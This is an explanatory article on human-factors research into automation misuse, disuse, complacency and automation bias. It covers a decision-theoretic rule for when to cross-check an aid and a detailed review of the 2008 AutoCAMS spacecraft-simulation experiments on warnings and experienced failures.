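# Automation misuse and distrust: how people respond when told that a decision aid may be wrong

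## Decision aids, over-reliance and distrust: the basic ideas

A decision aid is a system that alerts a person to a problem, diagnoses it or recommends an action, but leaves the decision to the person. Examples include collision alarms on ships, software that marks suspicious areas on an X-ray and chatbots that suggest a diagnosis. All of them make mistakes, and users have usually learned this from a trainer, a manual or the small print. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have found that some users follow an aid when it is wrong, while others reject sound advice.

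### One alarm, four outcomes

For example, an operator might monitor a cooling circuit in a chemical plant with a diagnostic aid that reads the circuit's sensors, sounds an alarm when it detects a fault and displays the likely cause. Her trainer has told her that the aid is good but not perfect. This is a general warning, because it leaves out when, how and how often the aid errs. A specific warning would give an error rate or name the faults that the aid tends to confuse. If the alarm sounds and the screen shows a leak in a coolant pipe, she can close the pipe at once, or she can first open the pressure and flow readings, which takes a minute or two and would reveal whether coolant is really escaping. Opening the readings is called a cross-check, which means comparing the aid's output with independent information before acting on it.

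| | She follows the diagnosis | She does not follow it |
|---|---|---|
| The pipe is leaking | The leak stops | Disuse: the leak goes on while she looks for another cause |
| The pipe is sound and a valve has jammed | Misuse: she closes a good pipe and the valve stays jammed | She looks further and finds the valve |

Misuse, often called over-reliance, means relying on automation when one should not. Disuse, often called under-reliance, means neglecting automation that would have helped. Appropriate reliance means following the aid when it is right and not following it when it is wrong.

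The operator does not know which row she is in. If she follows every diagnosis, she avoids disuse but misuses the aid whenever it is wrong; if she ignores every diagnosis, the reverse is true. The trainer's warning does not help her choose, because it is equally true in both rows. If it only makes her less willing to follow the aid, it moves her from the left column to the right whether or not the pipe is leaking, which reduces misuse but increases disuse. The pressure and flow readings do differ between the rows, so a warning that leads her to check them could improve her decisions in both.

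Both failures occur outside the laboratory, and *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, so the ship drifted off course and ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and so undermined their potential benefit.

### Complacency, automation bias and two kinds of error

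The table classifies outcomes, which depend partly on luck. An operator who closes the pipe without looking at the readings behaves the same way whether the aid is right or wrong. To describe her behavior, researchers need a term that doesn't depend on the result. Complacency is checking an automated system less than a stated standard requires. If the plant's procedure requires checking pressure and flow before closing a pipe, and she checks only pressure, she is complacent even if the pipe turns out to be leaking. The usefulness of this definition depends on the standard, and deciding how much checking is enough is a separate problem.

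Automation bias is relying on an aid's output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. The operator reads "leak" and then thinks only about which pipe to close. In *Automation*, a report to NASA on five experiments, the psychologist Skitka distinguishes two errors that can follow. An omission error is failing to notice a problem because the aid did not report it. For example, the valve jams, the aid misses it, and the temperature climbs on a gauge in plain view while the operator attends to something else. A commission error is following an aid's wrong recommendation, as when the operator closes the sound pipe.

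A missed alarm leads to omissions because the operator has nothing to react to. Only her own monitoring could catch the fault, and she monitors less because the aid normally does it for her. With a false diagnosis, the alarm has already drawn her attention to the circuit, and her mistake is to take the action the screen suggests. She can guard against false diagnoses with a minute of checking at each alarm, but guarding against missed alarms means watching through long hours in which nothing happens.

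One of Skitka's experiments shows how common both errors can be among people who know the aid is fallible. Eighty undergraduates flew a simplified flight simulation in which they had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge moving into its red zone. Half of them had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told these students that the aid was not completely reliable but that all the other instruments were. The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong directive on six others.

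Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six. Aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. They still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68, because they got about eleven more right than unaided students on the 88 ordinary events and about six fewer on the twelve where the aid failed.

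These students estimated the aid's reliability at about 82 percent, when it was actually 94 percent. Overestimating its accuracy was therefore not why they followed it, at least on average.

Authors disagree about which errors should be called bias. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) count an error as bias only if evidence against the aid was available to the user. If the pressure and flow sensors had been out of order, the operator who closed the sound pipe would have made a mistake but shown no bias. They also exclude errors that people make under an unreasonable workload. They divide the remaining errors into weak automation bias, in which the user never consults the contrary evidence, and strong automation bias, in which the user sees it and follows the aid anyway. A warning that the aid can err might prompt an operator to open readings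 she would otherwise have ignored. Telling her to look will not help if she already saw normal pressure and still closed the pipe, because her problem is with weighing the evidence.

A sharper objection to the term "complacency" is that it blames the operator. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, point out that the word carries a value judgment. They cite researchers who think operators often know an aid is unreliable and rely on it deliberately, to save attention for other work. The paper's own case is software that marks possible cancers on mammograms. The software increased some readers' errors on some cases, and this could happen even when readers said they mistrusted it. The paper describes one way this might happen without over-reliance. A more sensitive tool usually also marks more harmless spots, which the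 reader spends time dismissing. Under time pressure, the reader then searches the rest of the image less completely and misses a cancer. The objection is a good reason to use "complacency" only for a measured shortfall against a stated standard, and to leave the cause open until someone has investigated it.

### Trust and reliance

Lee and See distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. Explaining all this by saying that people trust machines too much confuses the two. Lee and See define trust as the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person has something to lose. They link trust to reliance using a model from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become behaviour if circumstances allow.

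A warning acts at the start of this chain, and its effect can stop at any later step. An operator may believe her trainer that the aid is "good but not perfect" and trust it as much as before, because most equipment she has used fits that description. She may trust it less but not intend to check it. Or she may intend to check every diagnosis but have no time when three alarms sound at once. A questionnaire that shows lower trust after a warning therefore does not show that anyone checked more. Skitka's students, for example, had a rather low opinion of their aid but followed most of its wrong directives.

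Lee and See also describe how well trust fits a machine in terms of calibration, resolution and specificity. Calibration is the match between trust and what the automation can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the automation's capabilities, and distrust is trust that falls short of them. Resolution is how finely a person's trust tracks differences in capability. Specificity is whether trust attaches to a particular function or moment or to the system as a whole. A general warning lowers trust in the whole system, which can at best correct calibration and makes it worse if trust was already too low. If the operator learned that the aid is excellent on leaks and poor on valves, her trust could become more specific, and she would know which diagnoses to spend the extra minute checking.

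### Alarms and silence

An aid that watches for faults gives information both by sounding an alarm and by staying silent. In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004), Meyer uses "compliance" for acting when the alarm sounds and "reliance" for refraining from action because no alarm has sounded. Most other authors use "reliance" for both. According to Alberdi and colleagues, undue compliance leads to commission errors, and undue reliance on silence leads to omission errors.

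Compliance and reliance should be treated separately because the same aid can deserve much more of one than the other. Suppose the aid in the chemical plant assesses the circuit 1,000 times and a fault is present in ten of them. It detects nine of the ten faults and gives a false alarm in 5 percent of the other 990 assessments. It will then sound about 59 times, and only nine of those alarms, roughly 15 percent, will be genuine. It will stay silent about 941 times and miss one fault. The operator therefore has good reason to doubt any single alarm but very little reason to doubt silence. An operator told only that "the aid may be wrong" would not learn of this difference.

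This kind of arithmetic underlies Parasuraman and Riley's (1997) claim that false alarms are a common cause of disuse. They add that such alarms often arise because designers ignore how rare the fault is when setting the balance between false alarms and misses. In *Operators' Adaptation to Imperfect Automation*, Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey (2014) explain that after many false alarms, operators respond late or stop responding because they have learned that most alarms are false. After misses, operators go back to watching the raw data themselves.

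Watching the raw data takes attention that other tasks may need. Onnasch and colleagues gave students three tasks at once, one of which was monitoring engine gauges with the help of alarms. The alarms never sounded falsely but missed between about 6 and 31 percent of the critical events. Every group with alarms monitored the gauges better than a group without them. However, students with the least reliable alarms had to pay more attention to the gauges, and did worse on one of the other tasks. They had what researchers call failure experience, which means they had encountered the aid's errors themselves rather than only hearing that errors occur.

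### Where the vocabulary comes from

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, observed that engineers install an automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is doing the job well. She did not think people could do this for long. Experiments on vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens, and an operator will not monitor a controller effectively after it has run acceptably for a long time. Requiring a written log does not solve the problem, she noted, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge also knew of a plant where operators switched the process to manual on the night shift unless managers were present, a behavior later called disuse.

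The term "automation bias" came out of flight-simulator research in the 1990s by Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and their colleagues. Mosier and Skitka set out the idea in a 1996 book chapter. Jovchevski and colleagues describe an early experiment in this research, in which an automated checklist recommended shutting down the wrong engine during a simulated fire. Three quarters of the pilots followed the recommendation, while a quarter made the same error with a traditional checklist. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley discussed misuse and disuse together and added "abuse", by which they meant automating a task without due regard for the consequences for human performance.

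Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) brought together the previously separate literatures on complacency and automation bias in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They concluded that the two phenomena overlap, that attention plays a central part in both, and that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias. If that is right, telling people that an aid may be wrong should do little good.

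### What a study can show about a warning

Many studies cannot test that conclusion because they warn every participant and vary something else. In Skitka's flight simulation, every student with an aid heard that it could err, and the comparison group had no aid. The students with the aid made many errors in spite of the warning, but the experiment cannot show how many they would have made without it, because nobody used the aid unwarned. The 2008 simulations with engineering students have the same limit, since they compared different kinds of training among students who all knew that the aid could fail.

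Other researchers randomly assign some people to see the warning and others to use the same aid without it. The difference between the groups is the effect of the warning. To interpret it, the researchers need cases where the aid is right as well as cases where it is wrong, because a drop in how often people follow the aid could mean less misuse, more disuse or both.

Other studies vary the content of the warning, for example by giving some users a general statement and others an error rate or a list of weak spots. These studies measure the effect of the added information, but without an unwarned group they cannot show whether the general statement had any effect. Only experiments that randomize the warning or vary its content can measure what a warning does.

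## How much checking a warning justifies

An experiment can show that warned people check an aid more often than unwarned people without showing that either group checks enough. When the operator in the chemical plant closes a pipe without opening the pressure and flow readings, she saves a minute or two, and the aid's diagnosis is usually right. Whether she was wrong to skip the readings depends on how often she should check them.

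### Missed faults and optimal sampling

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in *Attention and complacency* (2000) that nobody can prove complacency without first working out the best possible monitoring, an argument Moray returned to in a 2003 paper. Researchers had mostly judged users of a reliable system complacent if they caught fewer of its failures than users of an unreliable one. But a person with several displays can look at only one at a time, so even an ideal schedule leaves each display unwatched for part of the time, and some signals will be missed. On this view, complacency means looking too rarely, and a missed signal is weak evidence of it.

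Suppose the best schedule for the operator, given everything else she has to watch, is to check a gauge once a minute. If a fault moves the needle for only 20 seconds, she will see about one fault in three. Her record will look poor even though her monitoring is optimal. A colleague who checks every five minutes may have a better record just from happening to catch the only fault of the shift.

Moray called monitoring at the optimal rate "eutactic", monitoring below it complacent and monitoring above it sceptical. The sceptical category matters for the study of warnings because a warning can push operators past the optimal rate, and those who recheck sound diagnoses have less time for their other work.

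Like Alberdi and colleagues, Moray and Inagaki objected that the word "complacency" blames the operator. They wrote that the fault may lie in poor system design, in a passage quoted in *Complacency*, an article from the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance. The term remained in use, as did the idea of an optimal level of monitoring. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) defines complacency as "sub-optimal monitoring of automation performance". Anyone who uses that definition needs to know what optimal monitoring would be.

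### An optimum for one laboratory task

Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, calculated how much checking a warning justified in a simplified flight simulation. Participants steered with a joystick, kept two fuel tanks within limits and watched four engine gauges. When a gauge showed an abnormal value, an automated system normally reset it. The experimenters gave participants a general warning that the system would sometimes fail. When it did, a participant had ten seconds to correct the fault by hand.

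The model treats attention as a budget. Let x, y and z be the number of looks per second at the gauges, the steering display and the fuel display. Bagheri and Jamieson assumed that each look takes a second, so x + y + z cannot exceed 1. Each task has a cost that runs from 1, if the person never looks at its display, down to 0, if the person looks at nothing else. For the gauges, the cost is the share of automation failures that the person misses. For steering and fuel, it is the share of time spent outside the permitted range. The best schedule is the one that minimizes

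C₁(x) + C₂(y) + C₃(z), with x + y + z ≤ 1.

The researchers measured how badly people did when they looked at a single display in time with a metronome, set to several different rates. The solution was to look at the steering display every 1.5 seconds, the gauges about every 4.3 seconds and the fuel display every 8.5 seconds.

The best rate of looking at the gauges hardly depended on how reliable the automation was. Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions. The more reliable system corrected 14 of them and the less reliable one corrected nine, yet the best rates were 0.232 and 0.228 looks per second, respectively. The model measures loss by the share of the automation's failures that are missed, so missing two of two counts the same as missing seven of seven. Because failures come at random, catching a given share of them takes the same rate of looking however many there are.

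The calculated optimum depends on what counts as a loss. If each missed failure counted as the same fixed loss instead, looking at the gauges would be worth three and a half times as much with the less reliable system, and users of the more reliable one would be right to look less. At the calculated rate, a participant looks at the gauges about 140 times in a block, or 70 times per failure with the more reliable system and 20 with the less reliable one. Bagheri and Jamieson noted that "looking for nothing" so often is poorly rewarded, and suggested that this could partly explain why users of reliable automation do worse.

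Bagheri and Jamieson then compared the optimum with eye-tracking records from 24 people who each completed twelve blocks. People whose automation was always highly reliable looked at the gauges less than the other groups, and less than was optimal. Their monitoring got worse over the first three blocks and then improved, and by the eighth block it was about as efficient as everyone else's. Bagheri and Jamieson took this as evidence against complacency, which is supposed to grow with long exposure to reliable automation.

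That conclusion is open to question. Overall attention improved over time across all groups, but the improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). Improving after an hour also doesn't make up for looking too little during that hour. The eye-tracking data do support Moray's complaint about missed faults, though. This group's detection rate stayed low even as its monitoring improved, so detection scores alone would not have shown the change.

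The benchmark is idealized. It assumes that people never look away from the screen to use the keyboard and that they check at regular intervals, although a real operator would check a fuel tank more often when it was close to its limit. Bagheri and Jamieson used the benchmark to compare strategies and did not expect anyone to achieve it.

### When a check is worth its cost

A diagnostic aid poses a simpler problem than a row of gauges, because the alarm marks the moment at which the operator has to decide. Four quantities matter:

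- p is the chance that the aid's diagnosis is wrong.
- d is the chance that a check reveals the error, if there is one.
- L is the loss she avoids by catching the error.
- c is the cost of the check.

If she follows the diagnosis without checking, her expected loss is p × L. If she checks, she pays c every time and still suffers the loss when the check fails to reveal an error, so her expected loss is c + p × (1 − d) × L. Subtracting one from the other shows that she should check when

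p × d × L > c.

The left side is the value of a check. L and c have to be in the same unit, such as money or minutes of lost production.

The effort a check takes (c) and its chance of catching an error (d) both vary from fault to fault. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) used a simulated life-support system in which verifying most diagnoses meant opening two to four readings. Each reading took a mouse click and stayed visible for ten seconds. To identify the most complex faults with certainty, a person also had to intervene in the system and watch what happened. For those faults c is higher, and d is lower for someone who only opens the readings. A person who opens the right reading without taking it in spends the effort but doesn't learn whether the diagnosis is correct.

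The main drawback of checking a decision aid is often that other work has to wait. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated task for the operator's attention. But operators who sensibly weighed the benefit of checking against the delay to other work would also check less when they were busy. Evidence that busy people check less therefore doesn't show whether they are being careless or sensible.

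The rule leaves out the chance that a check will wrongly discredit a sound diagnosis. For example, a broken flow sensor can make a real leak look like a false alarm, and the operator then rejects good advice, which is disuse. To allow for this, she would subtract the chance of such a mistake, multiplied by the loss it causes, from the value of checking. Even a small chance matters with a good aid, because most of the diagnoses she checks are correct.

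### A worked example

As a hypothetical example, suppose a check reveals 80 percent of errors (d = 0.8), a caught error saves 100 units (L = 100), and each check costs 3 units (c = 3). If p is the probability that the aid is wrong, a check saves 80 × p units on average, so it is worth making when p is above 3.75 percent.

The operator does not know p, so she needs a way to express a guess and revise it. Statisticians often use a Beta distribution for this. With a Beta(a, b) distribution, she reasons as if she had already seen a errors and b correct diagnoses, and the distribution's mean is a / (a + b). She then adds 1 to a for each new error and 1 to b for each new correct diagnosis.

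Suppose she starts at Beta(1, 9), which puts her estimate of the error rate at 10 percent, with only as much confidence as ten cases would give her. A check is worth 8 units to her, more than the 3 it takes, so she checks. After 20 correct diagnoses, her beliefs have moved to Beta(1, 29) and her estimate is 1/30. A check is now worth 2.7 units, so checking is no longer worthwhile. If she had also seen one early failure, she would be at Beta(2, 29) with an estimate of 2/31, and she should keep checking because a check would be worth 5.2 units.

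The result depends heavily on how firmly an operator holds her first estimate. Suppose a second operator also starts with an estimated error rate of 10 percent, but bases it on a test of 100 diagnoses in which the aid made ten errors. Her starting distribution is Beta(10, 90).

| What the operator has seen | Value of a check, loose estimate | Value of a check, firm estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 8.0 | 8.0 |
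| 20 correct diagnoses | 2.7 | 6.7 |
| One failure and 20 correct diagnoses | 5.2 | 7.3 |

The first operator can stop checking after 17 correct diagnoses in a row, or after 43 correct diagnoses if she has seen one failure. The second operator would need 167 correct diagnoses even with no failures.

### What warnings and failures add

"The aid may be wrong" gives no value for p, the aid's error rate. Taken literally, it rules out only a rate of exactly zero. An operator who starts at Beta(1, 9) has already ruled that out, so the warning doesn't change her calculation, though it could help someone who believed the aid was infallible. She might still raise her estimate if she reasons that the trainer would not have mentioned errors unless they were fairly common. But the warning gives her no basis for deciding how far to raise it, so two operators who heard the same sentence could reasonably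 check at very different rates.

A specific warning gives the operator the aid's error rate. If that rate rests on good evidence, she should also give less weight to her own experience with the aid. An aid that is wrong 10 percent of the time has about a 12 percent chance of getting 20 diagnoses in a row right. An operator who knows the error rate can put such a run down to luck, but one who has had only a general warning has good reason to take it as evidence that the aid is reliable, and to check less.

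One failure is highly informative when failures are rare and the first estimate is uncertain. In the example, it offsets about 26 correct diagnoses. In Manzey and colleagues' experiments, too, failures affected people more than correct advice did. The calculation assumes, though, that the failure arose in ordinary use. A failure staged by a trainer proves that the aid can fail, and perhaps shows what a failure looks like, but it does not show how often the aid fails. A trainee who knew it was staged would have little reason to raise p. If she still checked more afterwards than a trainee who had only heard a warning, something else would have to explain the difference, such as having learned what to look for.

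A failure may also be evidence about only one of the aid's functions. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, found that people whose aid had missed faults during training monitored more carefully for missed alarms but did not check its diagnoses any more carefully. They may have failed to generalize, but the same behavior follows from the rule if a person keeps a separate p for each function, because a missed alarm is poor evidence about diagnoses.

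### Is it rational to check less?

So an operator who checks less after a long run of good advice may be reasoning correctly. The safety specialist Gemma Innes-Jones, in a 2012 paper that Aerossurance summarizes, similarly describes complacency as weighing the lower workload of less monitoring against the risk that the automation will fail. She recommends dropping the word "complacency" and asking whether the person involved in an accident saw the risk and, if so, whether they accepted it. An operator can get either step wrong, and the example shows by how much.

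The operator may misjudge L. If the true loss from an error is 1,000 units and she believes it is 100, after 20 correct diagnoses she values a check at 2.7 units when it is worth 27. She would need 257 correct diagnoses in a row before it made sense to stop checking. This mistake is easy to make when the burden of checking falls on the operator and most of the loss falls on someone else, such as a patient or a passenger.

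She may also treat what she has not seen as impossible. If she takes 20 successes out of 20 at face value, she puts p at zero, and then no loss, however large, would justify a check. Even perfect reasoning from personal experience can mislead. Suppose the aid's true error rate is 5 percent, so that a check is worth 4 units and is still justified. About 36 percent of operators will see 20 correct diagnoses in a row, and those who started at Beta(1, 9) will then stop checking. They cannot discover the problem from their own records, but the manufacturer can pool thousands of diagnoses, find it and tell them.

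Some people stop checking on much less evidence than that. Aerossurance describes a near miss at Bessacarr, near Doncaster in England, in May 2015, when a team of track workers walked back from their worksite while trains were still running. They had done the same earlier that day without incident, so they assumed it would be safe after lunch. No decision aid was involved, but the same arithmetic applies. For someone who starts at Beta(1, 9), one success lowers the estimated risk from 10 percent to about 9, which hardly justifies a change of habit when several people could die.

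The calculation also assumes that the operator finds out whether each diagnosis was right. In the chemical plant she usually will, because the leak either stops or continues. A doctor reading scans may not learn of a missed cancer for years, and diagnoses should not count as successes merely because nobody challenged them. When feedback is this poor, checking also improves the estimate of p for later decisions, a benefit the rule doesn't include. The error rate may also change after a software update or a change in the plant's raw materials, which would make past successes much weaker evidence about the next diagnosis.

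An employer can take the decision away from the operator by ordering her to check every diagnosis. The employer has good reason to do so when it knows more about p and L than she does. If she then skips a check, she is complacent even if the check was not worth making.

A standard for checking must be one that people can meet. Sharpe and Tyndall (2025), in *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, argue that perfect vigilance is fundamentally impossible, and Sharpe, Horne and Blacker (2026), in *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously*, add that motivation often does little to stop its decline. An order to open three readings at each alarm is easier to obey than an order to watch for missed alarms, and compliance is easy to verify. The 2008 experiments with engineering students set a standard for such checks by scoring participants on whether they had opened the readings needed to verify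 each diagnosis. The scores measure how completely participants checked, which may be more or less than the cost rule would have justified.

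## The 2008 student experiments in a simulated spacecraft

In both experiments, engineering students supervised the life-support system of a simulated spacecraft with help from a diagnostic aid. The experimenters told every student that the aid could fail, but only some students saw it fail during training. In one experiment it gave them false diagnoses, and in the other it failed to raise the alarm. Each experiment therefore compared students who had only been warned about failures with students who had also experienced them.

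A group at the Berlin Institute of Technology ran both studies, with 24 participants in each. The samples are small, but the software logged every mouse click, so the researchers could tell which readings a student had opened before accepting a diagnosis. Earlier researchers had mostly inferred complacency from the failures that people missed, a practice Moray and Inagaki objected to.

### How the simulator works

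The simulation, AutoCAMS, is a version of the Cabin Air Management System, a task that Hockey and colleagues developed to study how stress affects complex performance. As Bahner and colleagues describe it, five subsystems automatically keep the oxygen, nitrogen, carbon dioxide, temperature and pressure in a space cabin within target ranges. When something breaks, the student has to find the cause, such as a leaking or jammed valve or a faulty sensor, and order the right repair. An aid called AFIRA (Automated Fault Identification and Recovery Agent) helps with both.

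When AFIRA handles a fault correctly, events run in this order:

1. A master alarm comes on, and the student clicks an icon to confirm that she knows about it.
2. Along with the alarm, AFIRA displays a diagnosis and a list of actions. The list covers how to control the defective subsystem by hand for the time being and which repair to order.
3. If she wants to check the diagnosis, she opens readings of tank levels and gas flows, or a graph of the past four minutes.
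4. She opens a control window and keeps the defective subsystem within its range by hand.
5. She opens a maintenance menu, selects a repair order and sends it. If the diagnosis was correct, the repair is complete after 60 seconds.
6. AFIRA displays a success message. She makes sure that all the values are back in range and switches off the alarm mode.

Students can skip the third step, the cross-check. The readings stay hidden until a student clicks on them. This makes checking a little tedious but also measurable, whereas an operator can glance at a gauge on an ordinary control panel without leaving a trace.

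AFIRA can fail in two ways. If it misses a fault, it gives no alarm or diagnosis, and the student finds out only if she happens to open a reading that has started to drift. If it gives a false diagnosis, the alarm sounds as usual, but the repair AFIRA recommends does not fix the fault. In a later version of the simulation, which Manzey and colleagues used, the warning light stayed red after a wrong repair order, and the operator had to control the subsystem by hand until she sent the right one. This added at least a minute of work.

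The students also had two side tasks, writing down the value of one parameter every 60 seconds and clicking on a connection symbol as fast as possible whenever it appeared, about once a minute. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) describes a later experiment in which the researchers presented the clicking task as a test of the link with the spacecraft. The side tasks competed with checks for the students' time, as other work does in real control rooms.

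In the missed-alarm experiment, the students spent a four-hour session on the first day practicing fault finding and repair by hand. They did not use AFIRA until the second session, on another day, so any student who accepted a false diagnosis had already practiced finding faults without it.

### Scoring a check

For every diagnosis that AFIRA could give, the researchers listed the parameters that a person would have to look at to verify it. They then counted how many of these the student opened after confirming the alarm and before ordering a repair:

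verification score = relevant parameters opened ÷ relevant parameters needed

A score of 0 means the participant made no attempt to verify the diagnosis, and a score of 1 means the participant opened everything needed to verify it. The researchers used the list as their stated standard for measuring complacency, following Moray's argument for a normative model.

Suppose AFIRA reports a leaking oxygen valve, and verifying this takes three readings: the tank level, the flow rate and the history graph. A student who opens the tank level and the flow rate scores 0.67. A student who instead opens five readings from the temperature subsystem scores 0. A student who opens every field on the screen scores 1, even if she does not know what she is looking for.

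The score also gives every relevant reading the same weight, although some can be much more useful to the student than others. According to Reichenbach and colleagues, the relation between readings distinguishes similar faults, so opening one of two readings may be no better than opening neither, but it scores 0.5. A student who sensibly stops because the first reading already contradicts the diagnosis, on the other hand, gets a low score and looks careless. The averages are therefore more trustworthy for comparing groups than for measuring how well any one person checked.

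No comparable list exists for missed alarms, because no particular reading is the right one to open when nothing seems wrong. The researchers instead counted how many readings a student opened per minute during the two minutes before each fault, and called a low count complacency toward the alarm function. But without a stated optimal rate, the count can show only that one group watched more closely than another.

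### The false-diagnosis experiment

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey told a control group only that AFIRA might fail. The other participants also encountered false diagnoses during training. In the later test, they checked AFIRA's diagnoses more thoroughly than the control group did, although the researchers warned that such training might not remove complacency completely.

After working properly for a period, AFIRA gave a wrong diagnosis. Manzey and colleagues report that 21 percent of the 24 participants, or five people, followed it. These five had generally tended to accept the aid's diagnoses without verifying them properly. This was the first direct evidence that a habit of incomplete checking goes with commission errors, though many participants who checked incompletely did not follow the wrong diagnosis.

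Five commission errors are too few to show that encountering false diagnoses in training prevents such errors. If the two groups had twelve members each, only a split of five to none would have been statistically significant (p = 0.04). The difference between four errors in one group and one in the other could easily have been due to chance. The training clearly improved checking, and better checking plausibly prevents errors, but the experiment did not establish that it does.

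That gap may help to explain why later authors have judged such training differently. Bahner and colleagues called experience of failures "an effective countermeasure". *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, a later paper about software that helps clinicians prescribe drugs, lists exposure to failures among the remedies that have had little success, though it also notes that people who verify more make fewer commission errors. The 2008 training looks more successful when judged by its effect on how students checked than by how many wrong recommendations it stopped.

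The researchers also found that when no alarm was showing, participants who had met false diagnoses opened no more readings than the control group. They had apparently become suspicious of what AFIRA displayed, but not of the absence of an alarm. Bahner and colleagues wrote that this exploratory, post hoc finding did not allow a clear-cut interpretation, and it led them to run a second experiment.

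Manzey, Bahner and Hüper presented an experiment at a 2006 conference with the same comparison and main finding as the 2008 journal article, which appears to be the full report of that experiment. The two publications are best counted as one experiment, since counting them separately would count the same 24 people twice.

### The missed-alarm experiment

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey reversed the design. They recruited 24 engineering students, 20 men and four women, none of whom had used AutoCAMS before. They excluded one man who did not follow the prescribed procedure for detecting faults, which left 23.

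In the second session, the experimenters told all the students that AFIRA could fail and warned them to cross-check it. The students then trained with AFIRA for three 20-minute units, during which ten faults occurred. For half of the students, the "information group", AFIRA detected and diagnosed all ten. For the other half, the "experience group", it missed two and correctly diagnosed the other eight. To make sure these students noticed the misses, the researchers asked them to record every fault and gave them feedback on their detection after each unit.

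The test lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. AFIRA missed the tenth and thirteenth, misdiagnosed the fourteenth and handled the rest correctly. The researchers counted an omission error if a student had not switched on the alarm mode by the time a parameter went past the outer limit of its range, and a commission error if the student sent the wrong repair order that AFIRA suggested for the last fault.

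| | Information group | Experience group |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute before faults 1 to 9 | 14.43 | 19.06 |
| Omission errors at the first missed alarm | 80% | 18.2% |
| Omission errors at the second missed alarm | 22.2% | 18.2% |
| Relevant parameters opened per diagnosis, faults 1 to 9 | About 60%, no significant difference | About 60%, no significant difference |
| Commission errors at the false diagnosis | About 74%, almost equal | About 74%, almost equal |

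The experience group opened about a third more readings while the system was healthy, and it did far better the first time AFIRA failed to signal a real fault (the tenth fault). The groups did equally well on the second missed alarm (the thirteenth fault). By then the information group had experienced one missed alarm during the test, which seems to have been enough to close the gap. The thirteenth fault may also have been easier to notice than the tenth, but the experience group did equally well on both, which is weak evidence against that explanation.

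So the training helped only the first time the aid failed in use. That benefit matters more on a spacecraft, where the crew might not survive the first failure, than in a plant where missed alarms are frequent and do little harm. Operators in such a plant would soon learn the same lesson on the job.

Experiencing missed alarms had no measurable effect on how thoroughly the students checked diagnoses. Both groups opened about 60 percent of the relevant parameters, and about three quarters of the students, evidently 17 of the 23, followed the false diagnosis at the end. The six who rejected it had checked more carefully from the start. During the first nine faults, when AFIRA was always right, their verification scores averaged 0.89, compared with 0.49 for those who later followed the false diagnosis.

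That gap is the best evidence in either study that incomplete checking leads to commission errors, because the researchers measured the checking well before the error. It is still a correlation, since the researchers did not randomly assign students to check more or less, and students who open all the right readings may also be better at understanding them. About a fifth of those who followed the false diagnosis had opened every parameter they needed to refute it, a puzzle the Berlin group investigated in later experiments.

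Among the same students, commission errors had no visible link with how closely they watched for missed alarms. Those who followed the false diagnosis had opened about as many readings in the quiet periods as those who rejected it, and had made about as many omission errors. Bahner and colleagues concluded that omission and commission errors are independent. However, one of the two groups had only six people, so only a very strong link would have shown up.

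### Does distrust of one function spread to another?

Across the experiments, people who had met false diagnoses checked diagnoses more but did not watch more closely between alarms. Missed alarms made people watch more closely between alarms, with no increase in how much they checked diagnoses. Bahner and colleagues concluded that experiencing a failure changes how people respond to the function that failed, but not to the others. They connected this with what Lee and See call specificity, and noted that it contrasts with a 1996 study in which Muir and Moray found that distrust spreads between a system's functions.

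The cost rule predicts the same behavior from anyone who keeps a separate error estimate for each function. Suppose each student started with the loose estimate from the chemical-plant example, one error in ten cases. After training, the experience group had seen two misses and eight detections, so it would estimate the rate of missed alarms at 3/20, or 15 percent. The information group had seen ten detections and would estimate it at 5 percent. Neither group had seen a false diagnosis, so their estimates for that error would be almost the same, about 5.6 percent for the experience group and 5 percent for the information group. On these numbers, the groups had good reason to differ in how they watched for missed alarms but hardly any reason to differ in how they checked diagnoses.

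Bahner and colleagues call this specificity desirable because people who know which function is weak can focus their effort on it. But the students' trust in AFIRA's diagnoses was not well founded, since eight or ten correct diagnoses in training are weak evidence that the next one will be correct. Although the experimenters had warned them to cross-check, the students did about 60 percent of what a full check required, and most of them accepted the only wrong diagnosis.

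The statistical evidence for the finding is also weaker than the neat pattern suggests. The difference in readings opened between alarms was only just significant (F(1, 21) = 4.37, p ≈ 0.049), and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from practically zero to about nine readings a minute. If one or two students had clicked a little differently, the effect on monitoring would not have been significant either.

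The finding that the checking of diagnoses did not change is even less secure. Two of the researchers' four predictions were that they would find no difference, and a small experiment makes such predictions easy to confirm. Given the variation in students' verification scores, estimated from the reported statistics, the groups would have had to differ by about 0.24 for the difference to be significant. If the experience group had scored 0.70 and the information group 0.50, the researchers would still have reported no effect. Experiencing missed alarms might therefore have improved the checking of diagnoses by a useful amount without the researchers detecting it.

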